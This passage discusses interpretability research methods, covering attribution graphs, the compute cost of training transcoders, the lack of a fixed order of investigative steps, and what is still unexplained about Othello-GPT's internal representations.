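Starting with components makes such discoveries more likely, but the result explains little until the components are labelled. Attribution graphs take this approach with learned features instead of heads and neurons. Researchers can use them to find properties to probe for, but training the features first takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with five million features for a model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a processor used in AI data centres. Lindsey and colleagues report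 that the main picture in a successful graph is then usually clear within one or two hours, not counting further tests.

These cases don't support a fixed sequence. Some steps depend on others. Researchers need a candidate location for a property before they can test whether the network uses it, and they need some account of what a connection carries before they can explain what it does. But the candidate can come from a probe, an algorithm or a map of components, and later results often lead researchers to revise it. The researchers in each case chose the order that suited their problem, so their successes don't show that another order would have failed. Lindsey and colleagues believe that their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they acknowledge that they did not record their guesses beforehand or make a blind comparison.

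An investigation can therefore be nearly finished by one standard and far from finished by another. Researchers know Othello-GPT's main representation and can use it to control the network's moves. They have also traced how the network detects empty squares and found many neurons that recognise legal moves. They still can't explain all the ways it determines who owns each disc, how it computes some moves before the board is complete, or why some probability remains when they remove the neurons thought to produce it.
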